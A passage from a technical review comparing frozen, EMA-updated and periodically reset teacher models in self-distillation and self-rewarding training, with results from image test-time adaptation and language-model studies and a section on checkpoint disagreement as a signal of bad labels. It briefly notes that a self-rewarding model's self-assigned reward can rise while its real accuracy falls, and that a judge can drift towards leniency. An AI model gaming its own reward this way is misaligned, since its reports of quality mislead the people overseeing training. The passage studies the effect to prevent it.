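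The most direct comparison of decays comes from image generation. *PE-OPSD* (2026) trained an image generator for 500 steps with each of four teachers, one frozen and three updated with decays of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.9. A decay of 0.999 worked best, and the starting model still made up 61 per cent of that teacher at the end. With 0.99, which leaves less than 1 per cent of the starting model, results were slightly worse. With 0.9, the images had obvious defects and scored below those of the untrained generator, even though the training loss fell rapidly. The loss measured how closely the student matched its teacher, which is easy when the teacher quickly follows the student. The frozen teacher did as well as the best one early on but stopped helping sooner.

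Two studies found that frozen teachers worked better than updated ones. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied mathematics, using a teacher that sees the correct solution. On 100 problems of medium difficulty, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900 when it saw the full solution. Words that signal doubt or a second look, such as "wait" and "maybe", fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response.

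A student that imitates this style stops checking its work, although it doesn't know the solution. Kim and colleagues showed that a teacher's text can teach this harmful habit even when it is entirely correct. When they trained the model on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.79 to 20.21 per cent. After training on 800 correct responses written without help, its accuracy was 51.04 per cent.

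An EMA teacher makes this worse, because it picks up the student's growing confidence and then trains the student on it. Kim and colleagues tested a decay of 0.95, at which a student's contribution halves every 14 steps, and found that a teacher fixed at the starting model did better. This is evidence mainly against fast-updating teachers, since a decay of 0.999 would have passed on far less of the new confidence. Even the fixed teacher made the student worse at difficult problems, because the confidence originally came from seeing the solution.

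Only the other study, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), measured safety. It aims to extend a model's existing safeguards from languages with plenty of training data to other languages. A frozen teacher gave the best combination of safety and general ability. When the teacher was updated with a decay of 0.99, general ability declined, with only a marginal gain on one safety test. At 0.95, both safety and general ability collapsed.

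In Co-rewarding-II, by contrast, updating the teacher helped, even though the schedule also started near 0.99. The results probably differ because the teacher had more to learn there. On hard mathematics problems, the starting model's labels are often wrong, and a better student can improve them. In the safety experiment, the starting model already behaves well in the languages it teaches from, so updates from the student add little to its safeguards and can overwrite them.

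## Should the teacher be updated, frozen or reset?

The language-model runs in which an updated teacher beat a frozen one lasted only a few hundred steps. Researchers in image recognition have compared the two over tens of thousands of steps, and found that an updated teacher often leaves the student worse than if it had not been trained at all. Freezing the teacher usually prevents this but limits what the student can learn. Resetting the teacher or updating it occasionally falls between these two approaches, and works well if done at the right moment. These results again concern accuracy and training stability.

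### Test-time adaptation over long runs

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model keeps training on the unlabelled data it receives. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs might receive foggy images and then snowy ones, and adjust its weights using only its own predictions, much like a language model that trains on its own votes. Researchers in this field say a model has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the original, unadapted model.

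In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested what the teacher contributes by taking the training losses from two existing methods and removing the other safeguards. The consistency loss makes the student match the teacher's class probabilities for an altered version of the same image. The contrastive loss pulls together the features that the two networks compute for two views of one image and pushes apart the features of different images. They paired each loss with an EMA teacher (decay 0.999) and, separately, with a frozen teacher.

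The test images came from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The researchers ran through the sequence once and then 20 times in a row. They also used CCC, which Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RDumb*. CCC is a stream of 7.5 million images whose corruptions change gradually. The table gives the student's average accuracy in per cent.

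| Loss | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | none | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency | EMA | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency | frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive | EMA | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive | frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

The results differ little between teachers after a single pass. With the EMA teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second or third pass, and both students collapsed on CCC.

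Comparing the frozen teacher's 31.3 per cent with 18.0 overstates how much the teacher helped. The network rescales its internal signals using their mean and variance, and the adapted versions recompute these for each batch of test images. In the same paper, recomputing them without any training gives 31.4 per cent on ImageNet-C and 27.3 per cent on CCC in batches of 64. The frozen teacher therefore seems to have prevented damage under the consistency loss without teaching the student much. With the contrastive loss, the student scored about 5 points higher than recomputing alone and clearly outperformed its teacher.

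Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four complete methods and tested each on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of the 40 cases with EMA teachers, and in three with frozen teachers.

The effect of freezing the teacher depended in large part on the length of the run. Across the four benchmarks run for both one pass and 20 passes, with batches of 64, freezing lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points in a single pass and raised it by an average of 4.2 points over 20 passes.

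A slower average is a possible compromise between updating the teacher quickly and freezing it. The next table shows average accuracy over 20 passes at different decays for two of the complete methods. Without adaptation, the models score 56.5 per cent on CIFAR10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and 18.0 per cent on ImageNet-C.

| Method and images | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
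| AdaContrast, CIFAR10-C | 79.0 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 85.4 |
| CoTTA, CIFAR10-C | 10.5 | 14.9 | 55.9 | 78.3 | 68.4 |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 1.2 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 0.3 | 23.6 | 52.8 | 50.9 | 35.4 |

At a decay of 0.9999, the updated teacher beats the frozen one in three of the four rows. But when Sójka and colleagues extended a CoTTA run to 100 passes, the student with the 0.9999 teacher fell well below the one with the frozen teacher. A developer who chose between them after 20 passes would therefore have picked the teacher that did worse in the longer run. The paper gives the dataset for this test as ImageNet-C in the main text and CIFAR10-C in the appendix.

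The last row is the clearest evidence against freezing the teacher, which lowered CoTTA's score on ImageNet-C by 17.4 points. CoTTA also restores a random 0.1 per cent of the student's weights to their original values at every step, but the restoration doesn't explain its success, because CoTTA scored 53.5 per cent without it. The researchers think the frozen teacher held the student back. They also found that CoTTA misclassified more and more of the images that the original model had classified correctly, and they suspect it would collapse too in a long enough run.

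Updating the teacher for one pass and then freezing it gave CoTTA 45.0 per cent on ImageNet-C, between the two results. On another benchmark, the same schedule was 6.9 points less accurate than freezing from the start, so the best moment to freeze depends on the data.

### Why a slow average still drifts

Sójka and colleagues point out that the starting model's coefficient in the EMA, $\alpha^n$, tends to zero for any decay below 1. They conclude that the teacher eventually loses its anchor to the original model, but this overstates the loss, because every later student was also trained from the starting model. Their argument is stronger on errors. They split each change to the student into a useful part and an error caused by wrong labels. An EMA teacher contains old changes almost in full, so it eventually absorbs the errors too. It then produces worse labels, which cause larger errors.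 A frozen teacher also gives wrong labels, but they don't get worse.

Two equations show how much a slow teacher helps. They are an illustration invented for this purpose and don't come from any of the studies. Let $x_t$ be the student's position along some harmful direction, such as growing leniency, and $y_t$ the teacher's position, both starting at 0:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,(y_t - x_t) + h, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + c\,(x_t - y_t).$$

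At each step, the student moves towards the teacher at rate $a$ while a constant error $h$ pushes it away. The teacher follows the student at rate $c$, which is 1 minus the decay. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the gap $g_t = x_t - y_t$:

$$g_{t+1} = (1-a-c)\,g_t + h.$$

For small rates, the gap settles where $g_{t+1}=g_t$, at $h/(a+c)$. The teacher moves by $c$ times the gap at each step, and the student keeps pace, so both drift at a speed of

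$$\frac{ch}{a+c}.$$

With $a=0.1$ and $c=0.001$, this is about 1 per cent of $h$ per step. The teacher slows the drift a hundredfold but does not limit how far it goes. After 100,000 steps, the pair has moved by nearly $1{,}000h$. Reducing $c$ to 0.0001 makes the drift about ten times slower but does not stop it. With $c=0$, the teacher does not move, and the student stops at a distance of $h/a$, or $10h$, from the teacher.

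If a worse teacher also makes $h$ larger, as Sójka and colleagues argue, the real drift would speed up over time. The same equations apply when the push is useful, so a frozen teacher also stops the student's improvement at $h/a$. Updating should therefore work better than freezing while the student is learning mostly useful things, but not once improvement has stopped and the errors continue.

### Resetting the model

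Returning to the original weights from time to time also limits drift. With the numbers above, resetting both networks every 1,000 steps would keep the student within about $20h$ of its starting point.

Press and colleagues tested this idea in 2023, after finding that existing benchmarks were too short to reveal collapse. In their CCC benchmark, each image has two corruptions, one fading out while the other grows. They set the strengths so that the unadapted model's accuracy stays roughly constant, at about 34, 17 or 2 per cent depending on the difficulty level. A lasting fall in an adapting model's accuracy therefore can't be due to harder images. Seven published methods ended up below the unadapted model. One of them, CoTTA, scored 7.7 per cent at the medium level, compared with 17.3 without adaptation.

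Their own method, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets it uses the loss from an existing method, ETA, which makes the network more confident and skips images it is very unsure about. At the medium level, ETA alone scored 1.1 per cent and RDumb 38.9. The interval mattered little as long as it wasn't too short. In the tuning runs, accuracy was 42.1 per cent with resets every 125 steps, 46.7 with 1,000 and 46.4 with 2,000. ETA takes only about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy and then declines more slowly, so a reset wastes little time.

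Resets do more harm on harder data. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found that about 40 per cent of RDumb's resets at the hardest level of CCC lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, while the others raised it by an average of 4.32. The average reset therefore immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points. After a harmful reset, the model needed 214 batches to recover, a fifth of the interval between resets.

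Lim and colleagues propose resetting only when collapse seems near. A collapsing classifier assigns most images to a few classes, so their method averages the network's raw class scores over a batch, converts the average into probabilities, and measures how concentrated these are. If the concentration exceeds its running average, the method restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. The larger the excess, the more layers it resets. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most for earlier images back towards their previous averages.

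They added these resets to ROID, a method that already blends the original weights into the current model. At the hardest level, ROID's accuracy was 12.48 per cent alone, 15.41 with RDumb's periodic resets and 22.21 with adaptive ones. At the two easier levels, periodic resets slightly lowered its accuracy, while adaptive ones raised it by 1.5 and 2.3 points. In a comparison based on ETA, about 38 per cent of the adaptive resets still did harm, but the average loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches. Adaptive resets also increased computing time from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds per batch.

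This warning sign may not carry over to language models. In Ding's experiments, a network collapsed while its yes and no answers stayed balanced. A judge can also become too lenient without repeating itself.

*Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Roy, Moulick and colleagues, 2026) varies the decay instead. The less certain the student's predictions are on a batch, the closer the decay moves to 1, so those batches barely change the teacher. If the predictions become extremely certain, the teacher returns to its original weights. Whether this method beat RDumb on ImageNet-C again depended on the length of the run. Its error rate was lower with 2,500 images per corruption (59.5 against 62.7 per cent) but higher with 50,000 (57.5 against 53.2 per cent).

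Every reset also relies on a reasonably good original model. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that returning to a model that performs badly on the new data can do harm. Sójka and colleagues tested frozen teachers for the same weakness by adding random noise to the starting weights. Weaker starting models generally led to weaker results, but the methods with frozen teachers were no more sensitive to the noise than the original methods.

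### An early checkpoint that anchors one property

Freezing or resetting a whole model loses improvements along with errors. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a way to preserve one property of an early checkpoint while the rest of the model continues to learn. DINOv3 is an image model with 6.7 billion weights that learns from unlabelled pictures with an EMA teacher. It kept getting better at classifying whole images as it trained, but its performance at segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) peaked after about 200,000 steps and later fell below its early level. The model represents a picture as a grid of small patches, and the features of each patch had begun to resemble those of unrelated patches.

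The remedy compares similarities between patches instead of the features themselves. Let each row of $X_S$ hold the student's features for one patch, scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold those of the early checkpoint. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2.$$

Each entry of $X_S X_S^{\top}$ is the similarity between two patches, and the loss adds up the squared differences from the early checkpoint's similarities. If training rotated all the features together, the similarities would stay the same and the loss would be zero. The student can therefore keep changing its features as long as it preserves how similar the patches are to each other.

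The developers switched this loss on after a million steps, and segmentation improved markedly within the next 10,000. Every 10,000 steps, they replaced the anchor with the current EMA teacher, which the loss had by then improved. Checkpoints from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well as anchors, but one from a million steps was harmful. The anchor had to come from before the damage, and the developers could find when the damage began by testing on labelled segmentation data, but not from the training loss.

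*HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tumour tissue, uses the same method with an anchor frozen at 200,000 steps. But an anchor that protects one measured property may do little for another. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tried a checkpoint from a different training method as the anchor. This mainly improved the matching of corresponding patches across images in a smaller network, and mainly helped preserve information about the patches' appearance in a larger one.

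### Longer runs in language models

In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing run length in a language model. They trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions by self-distillation, with a teacher that receives a successful answer to the same question or other feedback. An answer key determines which answers count as successful, so the teacher has an outside signal that a self-rewarding model lacks. The table gives percentage accuracy at the end of separate runs of 100 and 300 steps.

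| Teacher | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| EMA with a decay of 0.96 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Copied from the student every 50 steps | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| Copied every 50 steps, frozen from step 100 | not tested | 76.5 |
| Copied only when the student has improved | not tested | 80.6 |

The EMA teacher was ahead of the frozen one after 100 steps and behind it after 300. Each gap is equivalent to about three questions on a 210-question test, so the change of order could be chance. The decline within the longer run is stronger evidence, since accuracy with the EMA teacher peaked at 79.8 per cent and then fell to 71.3, while the student's output became steadily more random.

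Replacing the teacher with a copy of the student every 50 steps was the best schedule in the short runs and the worst in the long ones. At step 150, the student's output happened to be unusually random when it was copied, so the teacher's output became just as random. Accuracy dropped to zero at step 189 and never recovered. The schedule failed in all three repetitions and in three more runs on biology questions.

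The most successful schedule copies the student into the teacher only if a minimum number of steps has passed, the average reward has risen by a set margin since the last copy, and the longest responses are not abnormally long compared with the average. It made copies at steps 45, 85 and 130. The teacher then stayed frozen for 170 steps, during which accuracy rose from 75.2 to 80.6 per cent. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218. That condition depends on the answer key. A self-rewarding model could meet it while collapsing, because the reward it gives itself can rise as its accuracy falls.

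Guo and colleagues conclude that a teacher's weights need to stay fixed for a period between updates, and that the age of those weights matters less. Their EMA teacher's weights were on average about as old as those of the teacher copied every 50 steps, yet it did worse in the short runs. But teachers copied every 3 to 20 steps scored between 59.6 and 67.3 per cent, with no clear trend across intervals, and all scored below the frozen teacher. Short fixed periods were evidently not enough, and the scatter suggests that single runs can differ by several points by chance.

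Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, offer a cleaner comparison. Their model averaged 67.43 per cent on five tests before it trained on mathematics. Afterwards it averaged 71.88 per cent with a frozen teacher and 65.34 per cent with an EMA teacher at a decay of 0.95. When they instead moved the teacher 40 per cent of the way to the student every ten steps, the same total amount of updating as the EMA, the model averaged 71.84 per cent. Copying the student completely every ten steps gave 72.94 per cent.

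The two equations above don't explain the difference between the EMA and the ten-step updates, because at $a=0.1$ both teachers would drift by about a third of $h$ per step. The equations include only a constant push, so holding the teacher fixed between updates probably helps by keeping brief fluctuations in the student out of the training targets.

Freezing the teacher did not prevent forgetting. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, the run with the EMA teacher collapsed after the third subject. The run with the frozen teacher did not collapse, but its mathematics score fell from 56.42 to 34.38 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards was slower on each subject but caused less forgetting.

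### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the runs differ in length relative to the teacher's memory. The number of steps times (1 − decay) is roughly how many times the teacher could have replaced its contents. The table gives this figure for experiments with known run lengths. The figures for the image tests are estimates based on the usual batch size of 64, with 5,000 images per corruption in ImageNet-C and 10,000 in CIFAR10-C.

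| Experiment | Decay | Steps × (1 − decay) | Better teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PE-OPSD*, 500 steps | 0.999 | 0.5 | updated |
| ImageNet-C, one pass, both simple losses | 0.999 | 1.2 | about equal |
| Co-rewarding-II, 300 steps | 0.99, rising to 1 | 1.5 | updated |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 0.9999 | 2.3 | frozen, narrowly |
| Guo and colleagues, 100 steps | 0.96 | 4 | updated, narrowly |
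| CoTTA, CIFAR10-C, 20 passes | 0.9999 | 4.7 | updated |
| Guo and colleagues, 300 steps | 0.96 | 12 | frozen, narrowly |
| CoTTA, CIFAR10-C, 100 passes | 0.9999 | 23 | frozen |
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes, both simple losses | 0.999 | 23 | frozen |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 0.999 | 23 | updated |

Updated teachers mostly do better in the upper half of the table, and frozen teachers in the lower half. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this pattern still needs testing.

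The last row may be an exception because there was more room for improvement. CoTTA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 18.0 to 52.8 per cent, so an updated teacher could gain a lot from the student. This could also explain why updating the teacher helped in Co-rewarding-II but not in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*.

Whether updating the teacher helps probably also depends on the task. A better method for solving equations remains useful on the next problem, but an adjustment to fog may be useless or harmful when the next images show snow. Over a long stream of images, useful changes would then cancel out while some of the errors accumulated. Updating isn't always necessary even when the student has much to learn, since Shafayat and colleagues' fixed labels did about as well as the student's own changing votes.

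No experiment has yet separated these explanations. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) lists a comparison of frozen, EMA and selectively updated teachers under equal conditions as an open problem. To settle the question for self-rewarding models, researchers could train the same language model on its teacher's majority votes for about 3,000 steps, varying only the type of teacher between runs. They would test a frozen teacher, EMA teachers with decays of 0.96, 0.99 and 0.999, and a teacher copied from the student at intervals, repeating each run several times. They would measure accuracy throughout using an answer key that plays no part in training, and use a fixed set of safety questions to check whether the model's values had drifted too.

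Comparisons of updated, frozen and reset teachers should use final scores. In Guo and colleagues' tests of their three conditions, the best score in each run was between 76.8 and 80.9 per cent, but final scores ranged from 0 to 80.6 per cent.

Half of the runs should use easy questions, which the starting model mostly labels correctly, and half should use hard ones. If run length determines which teacher works best, the two faster EMA teachers should lead at first but fall behind the frozen teacher by the end, while the EMA teacher with a decay of 0.999 should still be ahead of it. If room for improvement determines it, the frozen teacher should do best on the easy questions from early on and trail on the hard ones for all 3,000 steps.

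## Can disagreement between successive versions reveal bad judgments?

An average hides how much the judgments behind it differed. Five checkpoints that all score an answer 0.6 have the same average as five that score it 0.2, 1.0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Several methods treat the disagreement in the second set as a possible warning, and either give the disputed judgment less weight in training or discard it. This can catch judgments that change from version to version, but it misses errors that every version makes and wrongly flags cases where a newer version has corrected an older one.

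### Abstaining when checkpoints disagree

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that disagreement can expose errors. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, saved checkpoints throughout training and compared each one's label for a test image with the final label. If any checkpoint disagreed, the image received the score

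$$s = \frac{\sum_t v_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t}, \qquad v_t = 1 - t^{0.05},$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 over training and $a_t$ is 1 if the checkpoint at time $t$ disagrees and 0 otherwise. The classifier abstains when the score is too low. A single disagreement a tenth of the way through training gives a score of 0.109. A further disagreement nine tenths of the way through lowers it to 0.057, so late changes of mind count against an image more than early ones.

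The table shows the error rate, in percent, on the images left after the classifier rejects either the least stable ones or those on which the final model is least confident.

| Images rejected | CIFAR-10, by disagreement | CIFAR-10, by confidence | SVHN, by disagreement | SVHN, by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.07 | 6.07 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 10% | 1.83 | 2.78 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
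| 30% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

On CIFAR-10, the least stable tenth of the images contained about 73 per cent of the errors, compared with 59 per cent for the least confident tenth. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) restates the method and also finds that the course of training provides information that the final model's confidence does not. On SVHN, however, rejecting 30 per cent of the images instead of 20 hardly reduced the error rate. Most of the remaining errors were on images that the checkpoints had labelled fairly consistently. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can settle on the wrong label.

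These networks trained on human labels, so their predictions usually settled on the right class. A model that trains on its own labels can instead settle on wrong classes, as Arazo and colleagues' networks did.

A model can also find errors in labels it did not produce. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each preference label is correct, using the model's current state during training instead of a set of checkpoints. In one example, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14, and the answer labeled as better gave the right number followed by a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. The method estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label was correct. This kind of check provides less information when the model produced the label itself.

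### The self-rewarding loop

In the self-rewarding loop, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, one language model both answers questions and judges the answers. It writes several answers to each question and grades them, usually on a five-point scale set out in a prompt. The developer then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. The next round repeats the process with the updated model.

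The training method is usually direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It uses the pairwise loss for reward models from the first section, but calculates the score from the language model's own probabilities:

$$R(a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $a$ for question $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. An answer scores high if training has made it more probable. Researchers call this score the implicit reward, and the model can also use it to judge answers without a grading prompt.

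No step in the loop compares the grades with the truth. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward is the log-probability of the answer under the current model. The update shifts probability towards answers that were already likely, so if the most likely answer is wrong, it becomes even more likely.

### CREAM compares two versions' rankings

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the labels less certain when the judge is unreliable. If two answers are about equally good, a model forced to choose between them will choose more or less by chance, and DPO will then treat that choice as certain. Another version of the model may well choose differently, so CREAM uses the agreement between successive versions to set how certain the labels should be.

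The current model writes five answers to each question. Both the current model and its predecessor rank them by implicit reward, with the initial model as the reference. Five answers form ten pairs, and Kendall's tau compares the two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{10}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau+1}{2}.$$

Without ties, the consistency $C$ is the share of pairs that both versions put in the same order.

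The consistency measure describes the stability of the whole ranking, which can differ from the stability of the training label. Suppose the current model ranks five answers A, B, C, D, E and its predecessor ranks them B, A, C, E, D. They order eight of the ten pairs the same way and disagree about A and B and about D and E, so $\tau$ is 0.6 and the consistency is 0.8. If the predecessor had instead ranked them A, D, C, B, E, the versions would have disagreed about three pairs, for a consistency of 0.7. But the model trains only on the answers the current version ranks best and worst, A and E. The second predecessor ranking has the same best and worst answers despite its lower consistency, while the first has B as best and D as worst.

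CREAM then averages the consistency over all the questions and applies this one number to every label in the round. If $g = R(A)-R(E)$ is the gap between the two scores, the loss is

$$-C\log\sigma(g) - (1-C)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $g$ is $\sigma(g)-C$, so training widens the gap only until $\sigma(g)$ equals the consistency $C$. If the consistency is 0.8, the gap stops growing at 1.39. Ordinary DPO corresponds to a consistency of 1, for which widening the gap always lowers the loss.

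The researchers tested Llama-3 on five sets of questions about science, everyday situations and school arithmetic. The table shows its average accuracy as a percentage.

| Self-rewarding rounds | Ordinary loop | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

CREAM's gain is small, but it prevented a severe decline. The weaker model, Llama-2, saw its score fall from 49.35 to 40.08 per cent after two ordinary rounds, but rise to 50.51 with CREAM. A separate reward model, aided by the tests' own answer labels, raised its score to 59.35, so better judgments helped Llama-2 far more than softer labels did. GPT-4o compared answers from the two Llama-3 models after two rounds. It preferred CREAM's answers in 34 per cent of cases and the ordinary loop's in 21 per cent, with ties in the rest.

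It is less clear that CREAM works by detecting bad judgments. When the researchers used each question's own consistency instead of the overall average, accuracy after two rounds was 82.24 per cent, higher than with the ordinary loop but lower than with standard CREAM. They attribute the shortfall to noise in the individual estimates. The most successful version, which uses the average, therefore lowers the certainty of good and bad labels alike.

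The best constant chosen by hand gave only 81.29 per cent, although a constant should do nearly as well as the computed value. The computed value can change between rounds, which may explain part of the difference, and chance may explain some of it too. Reducing the weight of the ordinary loss to a quarter gave 81.32 per cent, so slower training alone did not reproduce the result either.

In the first round, the predecessor is the reference model itself, which makes all its implicit rewards zero, so CREAM ranks the answers by the predecessor's log-probabilities instead. The current model's reward subtracts those same log-probabilities, which tends to make the two rankings differ. The paper gives the average consistency as 0.39 in one table and 0.73 in another, for what seems to be the same comparison. Unrelated rankings would average 0.5. If training used 0.39, the loss gave more weight to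 the reverse of the model's own preferences, and accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. In that case, the limit on the gap mattered more than the direction of the labels.

By the next comparison, consistency had risen to 0.92 with CREAM, while in the ordinary loop it was 0.46, no better than chance. Some of this rise may reflect smaller updates, because a model that did not change between rounds would have a consistency of 1.

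### How often agreement hides an error

Successive versions can agree on many wrong judgments, as CREAM's figures suggest. CREAM reports that successive versions put 92 per cent of pairs in the same order, but that ranking accuracy was no higher than 70 per cent on tests with known preferences. The two figures come from different sets of answers, so combining them is only an illustration. If both held for the same 100 pairs, and the current version were right in half of the 8 disagreements, it would be wrong on at least 26 of the 92 pairs where the versions agreed.

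| | Current version right | Current version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions agree** | 66 | 26 |
| **Versions disagree** | 4 | 4 |

Disagreement exposes 4 of the 30 errors. Discarding the disputed pairs would raise label accuracy only from 70 to about 72 per cent. Even if the current version were wrong in all eight disagreements, 22 errors would go undetected.

Two judges with 70 per cent accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on 42 of the 100 pairs, exposing 21 of each judge's 30 errors. The labels on which they agreed would be right 84 per cent of the time. Disagreement is less useful when the judges' errors are more correlated, which makes successive versions of one model a poor choice.

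A model's own uncertainty fails to expose confident errors, so Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how improbable its answer is under a second model. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced the model's previous version in CREAM with an external reward model, Llama-2's average after one round rose from 48.83 to 50.16 per cent, while Llama-3's hardly changed.

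Successive versions of a judge also disagree when the newer one improves. Suppose the judge chooses between two answers to each question. Let $u$ be the share of questions on which the new version corrects the old one, and $w$ the share on which it makes a new error. The versions disagree on $u+w$ of the questions, and accuracy changes by $u-w$. A judge that becomes 10 percentage points more accurate must therefore disagree with its predecessor on at least 10 per cent of the questions.

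Li and colleagues report figures for answers to mathematics problems, though not for judgments. On one set of olympiad problems, further training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.5 to 56.6 per cent, but the new model failed on 9.2 per cent of all the problems where the original had succeeded. It must therefore have corrected the original's answers on 23.3 per cent. Discarding every answer that changed between right and wrong would have removed about 2.5 times as many corrections as new errors.

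### Two judges inside one model

A self-rewarding model can judge the same pair of answers in two ways, by grading them in response to a prompt and by its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods disagreed on 48 to 52 per cent of pairs during three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B, which is about the rate expected by chance.

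If judges with accuracies $p$ and $q$ make independent errors, a label on which they agree is right with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If two judges choosing between two answers have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 and make independent errors, the labels they agree on have an accuracy of 0.78. If the second judge's accuracy is 0.5, the figure stays at 0.7, because agreement with a judge that guesses adds no information. On RewardBench, the prompted Mistral-7B judge was right only about half the time, and the judge based on the model's instruction-tuned version was right about 60 per cent of the time. Labels that both internal judges agreed on were still more accurate than either judge's labels alone.

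The researchers trained the model only on pairs about which its judges agreed, and added a loss that pulls each judge's probabilities towards the other's when the other is confident. They tested the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 everyday instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After adjustment for length, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 10.81 to 24.92 per cent in three rounds. The ordinary loop ended at 10.74 per cent, and training with an external reward model ended at 15.91 per cent. In the last round, removing the filter for agreement lowered the win rate to 22.43 per cent, and removing the added loss lowered it to 22.69 per cent.

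A loss that rewards agreement between two judges could make their agreement less informative, because the judges can also agree by adopting the same mistake. That did not seem to happen in these three rounds. With the instruction-tuned model, labels on which the judges agreed became more accurate from round to round, whereas in the ordinary loop they became less accurate.

When the updated judge rejects a label from the previous round, Zhou, Guo and colleagues suggest that the old label may have been wrong and the judge may have improved. Their method therefore relabels the pairs with the latest judges at every training step, whereas CREAM would make the new labels less certain. The disagreement alone is not enough to determine which version is right.

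### Checking a vote against earlier labels

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses past judgments directly to set each new label. It trains a judge that writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. The judge makes eight judgments per question, each scored +1 for one answer or −1 for the other. The method adds the average of these scores to the average of all the labels stored for that question, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label.

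Suppose three votes favour the answer that counts as +1 and five favour the other, for an average of −0.25. If two of three earlier labels were +1, the stored average is 0.33 and the sum is 0.08, so the new label is +1 even though most current votes favour the other answer. If the two averages cancel exactly, the label is 0 and the question has no influence on the update, which is a narrow form of abstention. When every stored label is +1, only a unanimous vote for the other answer produces a 0.

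With Qwen3-8B as the judge, average accuracy on five tests rose from 70.9 to 73.5 per cent. Training on current majority votes gave 71.7 per cent, and training on human labels gave 72.5. Without the stored labels, accuracy was 70.4 per cent. The training still involved human labels, because the researchers had used them to remove questions that the judge always got right.

The accuracy of the labels themselves rose from 80.25 to 91.50 per cent over 320 steps. Accumulated history can't explain all of the rise, because accuracy had already reached 87.31 per cent after 160 steps. One pass through the data takes about 200 steps, so most questions would have had only the initial model's label by then. Late in training, about 9.5 per cent of the labels still contradicted the human ones despite passing the consistency check. Removing them changed the final average only from 73.5 to 73.3 per cent,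 so the remaining errors did little measurable harm in this experiment.

### Using old and new versions to keep answers distinct

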